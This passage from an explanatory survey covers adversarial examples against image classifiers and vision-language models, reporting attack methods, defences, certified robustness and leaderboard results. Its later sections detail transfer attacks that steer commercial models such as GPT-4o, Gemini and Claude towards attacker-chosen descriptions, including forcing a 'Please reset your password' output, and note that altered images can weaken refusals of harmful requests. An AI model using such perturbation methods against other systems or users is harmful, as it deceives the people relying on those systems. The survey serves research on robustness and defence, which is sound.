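In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed and colleagues tested whether images altered to fool networks also fool people. They added a layer that imitates the retina to each of several networks, attacked all the networks at once, and showed people the altered images for 60 to 70 milliseconds. People's accuracy fell by about 10 per cent, according to *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (Menn, Feng and colleagues, 2023). Elsayed's group suggested that such a short glimpse leaves the brain too little time to correct its first impression.

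Later experiments did not depend on brief viewing. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans Can Decipher Adversarial Images*, asked people to guess which label a machine had given to an image, and people did much better than chance on fooling images like those of Nguyen's group. But choosing between labels is easier than naming a picture, and many fooling images contain visible hints such as the red stitching of a baseball. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle Adversarial Image Manipulations Influence Both Human and Machine Perception*, showed people two faintly perturbed versions of an ordinary photograph and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. People chose the version altered towards "cat" somewhat more often than chance.

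Menn and colleagues averaged perturbations from many networks, because a perturbation made with one network looks like static that differs from one network to the next. They attacked each of 200 ImageNet photographs with 270 networks, using ten slightly noisy copies of the photograph for each network, and averaged the resulting 2,700 perturbations. Shapes emerged, such as the outline of a shark. When people saw only the magnified averages from the basic iterative method and had to choose among 20 classes, they named the class of the original photograph 80.7 per cent of the time, compared with the 5 per cent expected from guessing.

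These shapes were also the most damaging part of the perturbation. Four test networks classified 81.8 per cent of the unaltered photographs correctly. Perturbing only the area of the labelled object by about five levels reduced this to between 32 and 37 per cent, depending on the attack. Perturbing only the background reduced it to between 61 and 69 per cent.

In these untargeted attacks, the recognisable shape was usually a negative of the object already in the picture, which reduces the contrast of the features that identify it. This suggests that attacks work partly on features that people also use, rather than only by adding a secret pattern for another class. But people could recognise the shapes only after averaging and magnification. Menn and colleagues also tested a network on magnified perturbations from a single network, and it did no better than guessing.

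Calling the changes "incomprehensible" is therefore too strong. They carry some meaning for people, but they shift human judgements only slightly, while they can reverse a network's answer almost every time.

### Which explanations can be true together?

Most of these explanations are compatible if we set aside their strongest versions. Tanay and Griffin's tilted boundaries and the fragile features of Ilyas's group are largely two descriptions of the same thing. When a tilt makes a classifier more accurate, the classifier is using a feature that is useful but easy to change. A tilt that does not improve accuracy is a bug like those Nakkiran produced with wrongly labelled black and white pictures. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) similarly distinguishes attacks that use fragile features from "adversarial bugs" that do not.

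The sphere and cube theorems are compatible with either cause, because they concern how far away errors can be and don't explain why a network makes them. They conflict with the other accounts only if someone uses them to argue that adversarial examples of photographs are unavoidable. The MNIST results and the stability of human vision both count against that conclusion.

Both the models and the data are at fault, and the data plays a substantial part in standard attacks, though there is real disagreement over what an ordinary perturbation contains. The wrong-label experiment succeeded, which it should not have done if all adversarial examples were accidents, as the early idea of scattered pockets implied. Nakkiran's attack showed that some adversarial examples don't use patterns that predict the label, so the data can't account for all of them.

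How much each cause contributes probably varies with the model and the attack. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* points out that an attack exploits whichever weakness needs the smallest change. A defence that removes one cause may therefore only force the attacker to make a slightly larger change that exploits another.

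## Have defences removed the weakness?

No defence has removed the weakness, though the best ones have reduced it considerably. On small pictures, the leading classifiers of 2026 correctly label about three quarters of attacked images when the attack changes no pixel value by more than eight levels. An ordinary classifier gets almost none of them right. Many other defences looked just as strong when they were published, then failed once someone designed an attack against them.

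### Training on attacked images

In adversarial training, a network learns from adversarial examples with their correct labels. Szegedy's group had tried this in 2013, but their attack was too slow for large experiments. The fast gradient sign method was quick enough for Goodfellow and colleagues to make new adversarial examples throughout training, always against the network's current weights. They minimised an equal mixture of two losses, with g for the input gradient:

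½ loss(x) + ½ loss(x + ε sign(g))

With ε = 0.25, a maxout network trained this way misread 17.9 per cent of attacked MNIST digits, down from 89.4 per cent. Its average error on ordinary digits was 0.78 per cent, slightly below the original network's 0.94 per cent. The new network was larger, but size alone did not help, since a network of the same size without adversarial training had an error of 1.14 per cent.

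Simpler remedies did much worse. A network trained on digits with every pixel value randomly raised or lowered by ε misread 86.2 per cent of attacked digits. The ensemble of twelve networks misread 91.1 per cent of digits altered to fool all twelve, and still misread 87.9 per cent when the attack targeted only one of them.

When the adversarially trained network misread an attacked digit, its average confidence was 81.4 per cent, so a program could not catch these mistakes by rejecting uncertain answers. The 17.9 per cent figure came from the one-step attack used to train the network, and a stronger attack might have done more damage.

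### A stronger attack during training

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, combined the attacker's problem and the trainer's problem in one formula:

minimise over θ the average of [maximum over δ in Δ of loss(θ, x + δ, y)]

The inner problem finds the most damaging permitted perturbation δ for each image x with label y. The outer problem finds the weights θ that keep the loss low under those perturbations. If that loss were close to zero for an image, no permitted change could fool the network on it. But nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so an attack is used to approximate the solution, and the defence is only as good as that attack.

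Mądry and colleagues trained the network on images produced by projected gradient descent (PGD), which is the basic iterative method started from a random point within ε of the original image.

"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" tested whether projected gradient descent (PGD) finds the worst perturbations by running it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at very different perturbations, but with nearly the same loss. The paper conjectured that a network that resists PGD will resist any other attack based on gradients. It acknowledged that the search might have missed rare, more damaging perturbations.

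In tests, networks trained on one-step fast gradient sign examples with a large ε overfitted to those examples and had no resistance to PGD. Network size also mattered, because very small networks trained on PGD examples gave every picture the same label, although they could learn to classify ordinary pictures when trained on those instead.

The table gives the accuracy of their larger networks.

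| Test images | MNIST, ε = 0.3 (77 levels) | CIFAR-10, ε = 8 levels |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| Fast gradient sign | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD with as many steps as in training | 93.2% | 50.0% |
| Strongest PGD attack | 89.3% | 45.8% |
| Strongest transfer attack from a separately trained copy | 95.7% | 64.2% |

Without adversarial training, the MNIST network's accuracy fell to 6.4 per cent under the fast gradient sign method alone. On CIFAR-10, the same design reached 95.2 per cent on unaltered pictures after ordinary training, so the defence reduced accuracy on them by about eight percentage points.

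### Defences that hid the gradient

Adversarial training is slow because every weight update requires a new attack. Many researchers looked for faster defences, and several of these worked only by depriving the attacker of a usable gradient.

One defence, defensive distillation, trained a second network on the probabilities produced by a first one, in a way that gave the second network very large logits. Suppose the logits for "pig", "airliner" and "dog" grow from 4, 1 and 0 to 400, 100 and 0. The probability of "airliner" is then about 10⁻¹³⁰, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero, and the gradient of the loss also becomes zero. Attacks that needed this gradient failed. Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded every time because it compares the logits directly, which still change when the pixels do.

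Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found that such failures were common. They examined nine defences accepted that year by a leading machine-learning conference, whose designers claimed, without offering a proof, that they withstood white-box attacks. Seven of the nine hid the gradient. New attacks reduced the accuracy of four of the seven to zero and of two others to 5 and 9 per cent. The seventh kept 55 per cent on MNIST. The figures for three of the seven are for versions without the adversarial training that their designers had suggested adding.

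A simple filter shows how a gradient can disappear while the weakness remains. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of ten before the classifier receives the picture. The values 101, 102 and 103 all become 100, so changing a pixel from one of these to another has no effect. The gradient is zero for every pixel, and an attack that follows it never changes the picture. But raising a value from 102 to 106 changes the filter's output from 100 to 110, so the filter enlarges a change of four levels to ten.

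To get past such a filter, Athalye and colleagues run the picture through it but leave the filter out when they calculate the gradient. The filter's output is close to its input, so the classifier's gradient at the filtered picture still points in roughly the right direction. Each step is less accurate than usual, so the attack may need more steps.

Other defences transformed each picture at random, so the gradient changed from one run to the next. The attack on these defences averages the gradient over many random transformations, the same method that produced the turtle a classifier labelled a rifle. A third group passed the picture through such a long chain of calculations that the gradient shrank towards zero or grew extremely large. The attack on this group uses a change of variables to keep the gradient usable.

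Athalye and colleagues also list signs that a defence is hiding its gradient. These include a one-step attack beating an iterative one, a black-box attack beating a white-box one, and random search finding adversarial examples that a gradient attack missed. Defensive distillation had shown the second sign, since images made using a surrogate model fooled a network that had resisted a direct attack.

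An attack with no limit on how much it can change an image should defeat any classifier. Mądry and colleagues point to an earlier paper that reported 70 per cent accuracy when an attacker could change every pixel value by up to 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. An attacker who can change each value by just over 0.5 can turn every picture into the same grey square, so the test must have used far too weak an attack.

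These failures led to the rule that researchers should test a defence with an adaptive attack, one designed for that defence by someone who knows how it works. Many did not do this well. According to *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), other researchers soon showed that most proposed defences had been tested incorrectly or incompletely.

Adaptive attacks take a lot of work, and their results are hard to compare because each attack is different. The RobustBench leaderboard therefore uses AutoAttack, a fixed set of four white-box and black-box attacks, and restricts which kinds of model may enter. It also accepts results from adaptive attacks, and aims to show the best known estimate of each model's robustness.

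### A guarantee from random noise

Even a good test of a defence shows only that the attacks tried against it failed. A certified defence comes with a proof that no change to the image below a given size can alter the answer. Szegedy's group tried to bound how much each layer magnifies a change, but such bounds are far too loose for large networks. By 2019, exact verification methods could handle networks with up to about 100,000 units, too few for ImageNet.

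Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, avoided analysing the network by changing how it decides. Their smoothed classifier adds random noise to the picture many times, runs an ordinary classifier on each noisy copy, and outputs the most frequent label. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ for every pixel value. If the ordinary classifier gives the top label with probability p₁ and the runner-up with probability p₂, the smoothed answer stays the same for every perturbation with an L2 norm below

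R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

As in the sphere theorem, Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a fraction p of the area under the curve to its left. With σ = 0.5 and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, R is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64.

The proof considers the worst classifier that could have produced these probabilities. With two classes, that classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to the perturbation, with 90 per cent of the noisy copies on the correct side. A perturbation of norm d moves the whole cloud of copies towards the boundary, and the share on the correct side drops to

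Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.9) − d/σ)

Here Φ turns a point on the curve back into a share. The share reaches one half at d = 0.64, and the answer could change beyond that. Any other classifier with the same probabilities does at least as well, so the guarantee holds for a network of any size or design. Cohen and colleagues also proved that these probabilities alone cannot guarantee a larger radius.

The table gives their results on ImageNet. Certified accuracy is the share of pictures for which the answer is correct and guaranteed up to the given radius.

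| Noise σ | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | L2 radius (scale 0 to 1) | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 0.5 | 49% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 1 | 37% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 2 | 19% |
| 1 | 44% | 3 | 12% |

More noise allows a larger radius but hides more of the picture, so accuracy falls. The radii are also small. A change with a norm of 0.5, spread evenly over a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, alters each value by a third of a level. A change of four levels in every value, which RobustBench allows on ImageNet, has a norm of about 6.1, twice the largest radius in the table. The guarantee doesn't cover stickers or rotations, which usually change the pixel values far more.

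Smoothing also takes more computation each time the classifier is used. Nobody can calculate p₁ exactly for a neural network, so the program has to estimate it from samples, and the guarantee holds only with high probability. Suppose σ is 0.5 and the user accepts a one-in-a-thousand risk that the guarantee is wrong. If 100 noisy copies all get the same label, the guaranteed radius is only 0.75. With 1,000 matching copies it is 1.23, but the program has to run the network 1,000 times for a single picture.

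### The leaderboard in 2026

In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared the 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench with ordinary classifiers. The table gives the leading model in each category as of July 2026. CIFAR-100 is a dataset of small pictures like CIFAR-10, but with 100 classes.

| Dataset | Limit on the change | Leader's accuracy under attack | Leader's accuracy on unaltered pictures | Best ordinary classifier on unaltered pictures |
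|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 8 levels | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 0.5 | 87.28% | 95.51% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | L-infinity, 8 levels | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet | L-infinity, 4 levels | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.0% |

On CIFAR-10, with changes to each pixel value limited to eight levels, accuracy under attack has risen by about 30 percentage points from 45.8 per cent in 2017, even though the newer models were tested with AutoAttack, which is harder to withstand than the PGD attack used alone in 2017. The leaderboard's newest models date from 2024, so it may lack stronger ones published elsewhere.

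All four leaders use *MeanSparse* (2024), which modifies a network after adversarial training. It measures the average and standard deviation of each internal feature over the training set, then replaces values close to the average with the average. If a feature averages 2 and the band extends 0.1 on each side, 1.95 and 2.08 both become 2, so an attacker can no longer use changes within the band. The gradient is zero within the band, as it was with the rounding filter, so AutoAttack's black-box part, which needs no gradient, is an important check on these models.

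Researchers are also still trying to reduce the computation needed for adversarial training. Fast methods use a weaker attack during training, but the network can suddenly lose its resistance to stronger attacks, a failure known as catastrophic overfitting. In November 2026, *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* described a fast method that failed in half its runs, and a safeguard that prevented the failure in all four runs. With the safeguard, a small network correctly classified 50.45 per cent of CIFAR-10 images under AutoAttack, with pixel changes limited to eight levels.

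### Why does robustness cost accuracy?

The best ordinary classifiers differ from the robust ones in design and often in training data, so the table exaggerates the accuracy lost to the defence. Bunzel therefore also compared each robust model with an ordinary one of the same or a similar design. On unaltered pictures, the robust models were less accurate by an average of 3.5 points for CIFAR-10 with the L2 limit, 7.6 for CIFAR-10 with the L-infinity limit, 8.5 for ImageNet and 17.5 for CIFAR-100. About half of these comparisons used a similar design because nobody had published a figure for the exact one. Using only exact matches reduced the CIFAR-100 difference to 14 points and changed the others little.

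Fragile features are one explanation. In the earlier example, feature A identified the class in 84 per cent of cases, while feature B was almost always right but differed between the classes by only 0.2. Suppose an attacker can shift each feature by 0.2. A classifier that relies on B is almost perfect on unaltered images but always wrong under attack. One that uses only A is right 84 per cent of the time on unaltered images and 79 per cent under attack. Ignoring B makes the second classifier more robust but less accurate.

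Researchers disagree on whether this trade-off is unavoidable for real images. Bunzel cites a theoretical analysis that found it inherent, and later work that argued better training could achieve both aims. In the leaderboard's data, the gap has narrowed over the years but not closed. Only two of the robust models were more accurate on unaltered pictures than the ordinary model used for comparison, both by about 0.4 points.

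### Can larger models close the gap?

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, estimated how far more computing power could take adversarial training on CIFAR-10. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million artificial pictures, and fitted formulas such as

loss = A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ + E

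N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training pictures. The first two terms shrink as N and D grow, but E stays the same. Another version of the formula accounts for the quality of the artificial pictures.

The formulas helped them choose a better balance between network size and data, and their best network reached 73.71 per cent accuracy against AutoAttack, a record at the time. But the formulas also predict that accuracy will level off near 90 per cent, even with unlimited perfect data. Matching human accuracy would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of the time. That estimate could be far off, because it extends the trend to about a billion times the computation used for their best network, which took a little over 10²¹ operations.

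The predicted ceiling may partly reflect the test itself. Three members of the team and GPT-4 labelled the 2,629 attacked pictures that the team's best network had got wrong. The team judged that 727 no longer clearly showed the original object. Some of these showed nothing recognisable, while others seemed to show the wrong object, and most of the people made the same mistake as the network. These pictures are not adversarial examples in the usual sense, because people no longer see the original object in them.

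Assuming people would have recognised all the pictures that the network got right, their average accuracy on the whole test would be about 90 per cent, close to the predicted ceiling. With the 727 pictures removed, the network scored 79.49 per cent and people 96.46 per cent. Both did better, but the gap stayed at about 17 points. The study is small and its participants were the researchers themselves, but it suggests that the faulty pictures help explain why people don't get a perfect score, not why the network scores lower than they do.

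*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) found that the average success rate of attacks fell by about 13 percentage points for every tenfold increase in a model's parameters. However, the attacks were random noise, masks and image corruptions, which are easier to withstand than attacks that use the model's gradients. The result shows that larger models cope better with damaged pictures, but it doesn't show that they resist someone who searches for their weak points.

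In *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe robustness to small perturbations as a toy problem that is still largely unsolved after a decade, and write that many tests of defences still lack rigour. The leaderboard supports the first point, since even the best CIFAR-10 model fails on a quarter of the attacked pictures. It also shows clear progress, but on a problem with an exact limit on the size of the perturbation and a simple measure of success.

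Rando and colleagues expect progress to be slower for language models, where researchers have no agreed limit on what an attacker can do and often no exact definition of a harmful answer. They accept that newer models may be harder to attack on average, but see little improvement in the worst case. They recommend that researchers who want to understand the weakness should study narrow, well-defined problems, as work on small perturbations did, because they cannot otherwise tell whether a defence has worked.

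## Can today's image-describing models still be steered?

An attacker can still steer today's image-describing models towards a chosen subject, but can seldom dictate the details without access to the model. Like Show and Tell, these models have an encoder that turns a picture into numbers and a network that turns those numbers into words. Both parts are now far larger, and the second is a general language model trained on a vast amount of text. These vision-language models can also answer questions about a picture and follow instructions.

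### The new encoder and the new writer

Many of these models take their encoder from CLIP, which consists of one network for pictures and one for text. Each network outputs a list of numbers, called an embedding. Training on 400 million captioned pictures gave each picture an embedding similar to that of its caption. CLIP measures similarity by the cosine of the angle between two embeddings u and v:

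cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), it is 24/25, or 0.96.

OpenFlamingo, an open model with nine billion parameters, connects CLIP's image encoder to a language model through attention layers, which let the language model use the image as it generates text. LLaVA, another open model, uses a small adapter network to convert the encoder's output into a form its language model can process. The developers of both models left CLIP's encoder unchanged when they trained these connections.

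These models still write word by word, so anyone who has the weights can compute the gradient of a sentence's probability with respect to the pixels, as Show-and-Fool did in 2017. But each gradient takes more computation because the models are larger, and companies keep the weights of their best models private. A commercial service may also resize, compress or filter a picture before the model receives it.

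### Exact sentences from an open model

Schlarmann and Hein (2023), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, attacked OpenFlamingo with full access to its weights. They used a form of projected gradient descent to maximise the log-probability of a target sentence, and limited the change in each pixel value to at most either one or four levels out of 255. An attack succeeded if the output contained the exact target sentence, which is almost as strict as the test for Show-and-Fool, where no extra words were allowed.

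OpenFlamingo can also receive four captioned example pictures before the one it has to describe. The table shows how often the attack succeeded without examples, with unaltered examples, and with examples the attacker also altered.

| Target sentence | Limit | No examples | Unaltered examples | Altered examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Please reset your password" | 1 level | 51.7% | 53.2% | 86.0% |
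| "Please reset your password" | 4 levels | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| "A person suffers severe side effects after vaccination" | 1 level | 4.0% | 4.3% | 23.2% |
| "A person suffers severe side effects after vaccination" | 4 levels | 83.8% | 89.3% | 100% |

The success rates were low partly because Schlarmann and Hein only had enough computing power to run these attacks for 500 steps. In a smaller test with a limit of one level, raising the number of steps from 500 to 5,000 increased the success rate from 56 to 83 per cent.

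Show-and-Fool took its target captions from the captioner's own output. A language model has learned to write about almost anything, so an attacker can choose from a much wider range of target sentences, including ones that are nothing like a caption, such as a request to reset a password.

Schlarmann and Hein also ran untargeted attacks, which lowered the probability of a correct caption. They scored the results with CIDEr, which counts the phrases a caption shares with human captions, giving rare phrases more weight. OpenFlamingo's score on MSCOCO photographs fell from 84.0 to 9.6 with changes of one level and to 1.7 with changes of four levels. For comparison, human captions assigned to the wrong photographs scored 3.0.

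Many of the wrong captions at one level were grammatical, such as "A pug in an onion" for a picture of bananas. At four levels, one caption just repeated "spider web", much like the run of "green" that Xu and colleagues got from an early captioner.

### Why a shared encoder helps the attacker

If two models use the same encoder f, they describe a picture x as g₁(f(x)) and g₂(f(x)), where g₁ and g₂ are their connecting layers and language models. An attacker who changes x by δ so that f(x + δ) is close to f(target) gives g₁ and g₂ nearly the same input as the target picture would, without needing to know anything about either. Sabour's group had already matched one picture's internal values to another's in 2015.

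*Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) tested whether pictures altered to fool one model also fool another. It used OpenFlamingo and LLaVA, which share CLIP's encoder but have different language models. Pictures altered by up to four levels to spoil OpenFlamingo's captions cut LLaVA's CIDEr score from 115.5 to 25.5. Pictures made to fool LLaVA cut OpenFlamingo's score from 79.7 to 8.3.

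Cui (2024) suggests that studying how visual attacks transfer to vision-language models may be the same as studying how they transfer to the vision part alone. In Cui's tests of three open models, attacks reduced accuracy most on questions about an object's type or properties, such as "what animal".

Companies do not usually reveal which encoder a commercial model uses. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *How Robust is Google's Bard to Adversarial Image Attacks?*, tried to fool Google's chatbot Bard with surrogate models instead. One of their attacks pushed a picture's embeddings away from the original ones in several public encoders at once:

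maximise Σᵢ ‖fᵢ(x) − fᵢ(original)‖², subject to ‖x − original‖∞ ≤ 16 levels

Another attack used three complete open vision-language models as surrogates and maximised the probability of a false description. Dong and colleagues counted a success whenever Bard got the main object wrong, whatever it named instead. Of 100 altered pictures, the encoder attack fooled Bard on 22 and the full-model attack on 10. Dong and colleagues suggest that encoders resemble one another more than language models do, but the two attacks also used different surrogates, so the comparison isn't clean.

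Attacks on more encoders seemed to fool Bard more often. In a test on 20 pictures, attacks on one encoder succeeded at most 5 per cent of the time, attacks on two 10 to 15 per cent, and attacks on three 20 per cent. Each picture accounts for five percentage points, so the trend is more reliable than the exact figures.

The 100 pictures from the encoder attack also fooled GPT-4V on 45 per cent of attempts, Microsoft's Bing Chat on 26 per cent and Baidu's ERNIE Bot on 86 per cent. Bing Chat rejected another 30 per cent of the pictures because it detected noise in them.

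### Choosing what a commercial model describes

An attacker who wants a model to describe a particular subject can alter an image so that its embedding matches that of a picture showing the subject. AttackVLM, a method from 2023, did this with CLIP and a similar model as surrogates. Matching the embedding of a target picture worked better than matching that of a target text. But Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested AttackVLM on commercial models in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* and found that it fooled them in at most 2 per cent of cases.

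Li and colleagues noticed that the perturbations from failed attacks looked like uniform noise without recognisable details. The commercial models often described such pictures with vague words such as "blurry" or "abstract". Li and colleagues' attack uses three versions of CLIP as surrogates and compares a different random crop of the altered picture with the target at every step, so each part of the picture has to suggest the target on its own. Comparing the whole picture every time gave a closer match on the surrogates but the lowest success rate on the commercial models, because the perturbation overfitted to the surrogates.

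To score an attack, Li and colleagues had the commercial model describe both the altered picture and the target picture. Another language model then rated the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, and anything above 0.3 counted as a success. They also listed keywords for each target by hand, such as "kid, eating, cake", and checked how many appeared in the description of the altered picture. The table gives the results for 100 pictures.

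| Limit and test | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Claude 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 levels, similarity above 0.3 | 26% | 11% | 1% |
| 8 levels, similarity above 0.3 | 82% | 46% | 5% |
| 16 levels, similarity above 0.3 | 95% | 78% | 29% |
| 16 levels, at least half the keywords | 54% | 53% | 18% |
| 16 levels, all the keywords | 13% | 11% | 3% |

The 95 per cent success rate against GPT-4o is not comparable with Show-and-Fool's similar rate, which counted only exact matches to the target sentence and required full access to the captioner. Li and colleagues had no such access, changed the images much more, and usually conveyed only part of the target's content.

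Models that reason before they answer were no safer. The attack succeeded 94 per cent of the time on OpenAI's o1. On Claude 3.7, it succeeded 37 per cent of the time without extended reasoning and 35 per cent with it. Li and colleagues suggest that these models reason only in text, after the vision part has misread the picture.

### Results from 2026

*Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest of these tests, on six open and eleven commercial models. The attack uses five public encoders and matches small regions of the picture as well as the whole. It also varies the picture's brightness and colour balance at each step, so that the perturbation does not depend on exact pixel values. In a test on 100 pairs of pictures, the average success rate on six commercial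 models fell from 85.5 to 67.5 per cent without this variation.

The main test used 1,000 pairs of pictures for each model and again allowed changes of up to 16 levels. An attack counted as successful if GPT-4o rated the similarity of the two descriptions at 0.5 or more, a score that Jia and colleagues take to mean the two have the same subject. The results for the last three models in the table come from a further round of tests in August 2026.

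| Model | Attack by Li and colleagues | Best earlier attack | Attack by Jia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 28.5% | 45.4% | 69.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 53.5% | 72.4% | 82.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 30.9% | 67.3% | 77.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | not tested | 32.3% | 61.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | not tested | 68.3% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | not tested | 71.3% | 81.2% |

The other two versions of GPT-5.6, Luna and Terra, gave in to 55.7 and 59.6 per cent of the attacks.

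A language model is an imperfect judge, but this one almost never passed unrelated descriptions as similar, since the weakest attack in the comparison averaged only 0.1 per cent across six commercial models. AnyAttack, an older method, averaged 0.6 per cent, though it had reached 42 per cent on GPT-4o in Li and colleagues' test. The newer models may resist it better, but the stricter threshold must also have lowered its score.

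Claude was by far the hardest target in 2025. In the 2026 test, however, Li and colleagues' attack, now with five surrogates, worked better on Claude Opus 4.8 than on any of the other five commercial models, despite the stricter threshold. Newer versions of a model were not reliably safer. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reports success rates of 69.2 per cent on Claude 4.6 and 76.5 per cent on Claude 4.7. Jia and colleagues' attack did worse on GPT-5.6 than on GPT-5.5, but better on Gemini 3.7 Flash than on Gemini 3.5 Flash.

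The rates drop sharply when the two descriptions have to agree closely. In *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026), the strongest attack met a similarity threshold of 0.9 in 3 to 4 per cent of cases on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, 4 to 5 per cent on three Gemini models and 12 to 15 per cent on Claude 4.6, counting versions with and without extended reasoning. This threshold may be too strict, since two good descriptions of the same picture can mention different details. But the low rates confirm that these attacks control the subject of a description much better than its details.

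The attacks can also work in the standard browser interfaces that customers use. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) shows GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in those interfaces describing an altered panda as a dog and an altered pizza in terms of elephants. These are selected examples, so they show that such attacks are possible but not how often they succeed.

Li's and Jia's groups used pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, and larger ones may be harder to attack. Dong and colleagues tried to hide faces from Bard's face detector with changes of up to 32 levels. They succeeded on 38 per cent of pictures of 250 by 250 pixels but only 7 per cent of those of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. The two sets showed different faces, so size may not be the only reason for the difference.

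None of these studies tested GPT-6, Claude Fable or Gemini 4, the newest model families at the end of 2026. How well these models resist the same attacks is therefore unknown, although the results for earlier versions give little reason to assume they are immune.

### One change for many pictures

Some newer attacks, like the universal perturbations of 2016, use a single change for any picture, but they also let the attacker choose what the model describes. In *CaptionFool*, Parekh (2026) altered 7 of the 577 patches that a captioning model divides a picture into, about 1.2 per cent of the image. The same alteration produced the chosen caption on 94 to 96 per cent of pictures. *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization* (2026) is, by its own account, the first study of universal attacks that steer commercial models towards a chosen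 target, and it reports strong results.

### Filtering the picture

A service could try to remove the perturbation before the model receives the picture. Jia and colleagues tested six such filters on six commercial models, using 100 pairs of pictures. Without a filter, their attack succeeded 85.5 per cent of the time. JPEG compression reduced this to 80.3 per cent, and replacing each pixel value with the median of its neighbourhood reduced it to 60.5 per cent. The best filter, a network trained to clean pictures, reduced it only to 58.7 per cent.

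The success rate without a filter was about ten points higher than in the main test on the same six models, so these pairs were probably easier to attack. The reductions from filtering are therefore more informative than the success rates. An attack designed to get past a particular filter might succeed more often.

### Robust encoders and their cost

Schlarmann and colleagues tried to repair the encoder instead. Their method, FARE, trains a copy φ of CLIP's encoder so that its output for an attacked picture stays close to the original encoder's output for the unaltered one:

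minimise the average of [maximum over z of ‖φ(z) − φ_original(x)‖²], with ‖z − x‖∞ ≤ ε

This is adversarial training with embeddings in place of labels. The new encoder can replace the old one in LLaVA without retraining the language model, and the extra training takes about 0.2 per cent of the computation used to train CLIP.

An older method, TeCoA, trains the encoder to match ImageNet pictures with the names of their classes. Its loss depends only on the angle between embeddings, so training can change their length without penalty. For example, the embeddings (3, 4) and (6, 8) have a cosine similarity of 1, but a language model trained to interpret the first may misinterpret the second. FARE penalises the distance between the two embeddings, which is 5 in this example.

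To test the encoders in LLaVA, Schlarmann and colleagues tried to make the model output each of six target texts for 25 pictures. Each attack ran for 10,000 steps and changed each pixel value by up to four levels. The table also gives a score for how well LLaVA recognises whether an object is in a picture, since these models sometimes report things that aren't there.

| Encoder | Limit in training | Exact target text forced | CIDEr, ordinary pictures | CIDEr, attacked pictures | Object recognition score |
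|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | none | 100% | 115.5 | 3.1 | 84.5 |
| TeCoA | 4 levels | 0% | 88.3 | 35.3 | 72.2 |
| FARE | 2 levels | 2% | 109.9 | 31.0 | 80.8 |
| FARE | 4 levels | 0% | 102.4 | 40.9 | 76.3 |

FARE stopped attackers from making the model produce a sentence they had chosen, but they could still make its descriptions worse. Even with the stronger version of FARE, captions of attacked pictures scored less than half as high as captions of ordinary ones. Training against larger changes to the pictures also made LLaVA worse at describing ordinary pictures and more likely to report objects that were not there.

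Pictures made to fool the original encoder had little effect on models with a FARE encoder. A private FARE encoder might still be vulnerable, because an attacker could make the pictures using another robust encoder instead. Adversarially trained classifiers tend to share weaknesses, and robust encoders may too.

Later work has improved on FARE. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), most targeted attacks on LLaVA with a FARE encoder succeeded again when the limit rose to eight levels. The paper's own encoders suppressed the attacks and kept the captions good. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) notes that training on class labels, as TeCoA does, tends to overfit to the training data. It instead uses detailed captions to guide the attacks during training. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model*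 (2026) also fine-tunes CLIP and tests the result inside LLaVA.

Encoders made robust to attacks may do worse than standard ones on naturally difficult images. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) tested vision-language models on such images in classification, segmentation and question answering, and found that robust versions of CLIP did worse than the original in most cases.

Altered pictures can also make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. In preliminary tests on LLaVA, Schlarmann and colleagues found that robust encoders reduced this effect.
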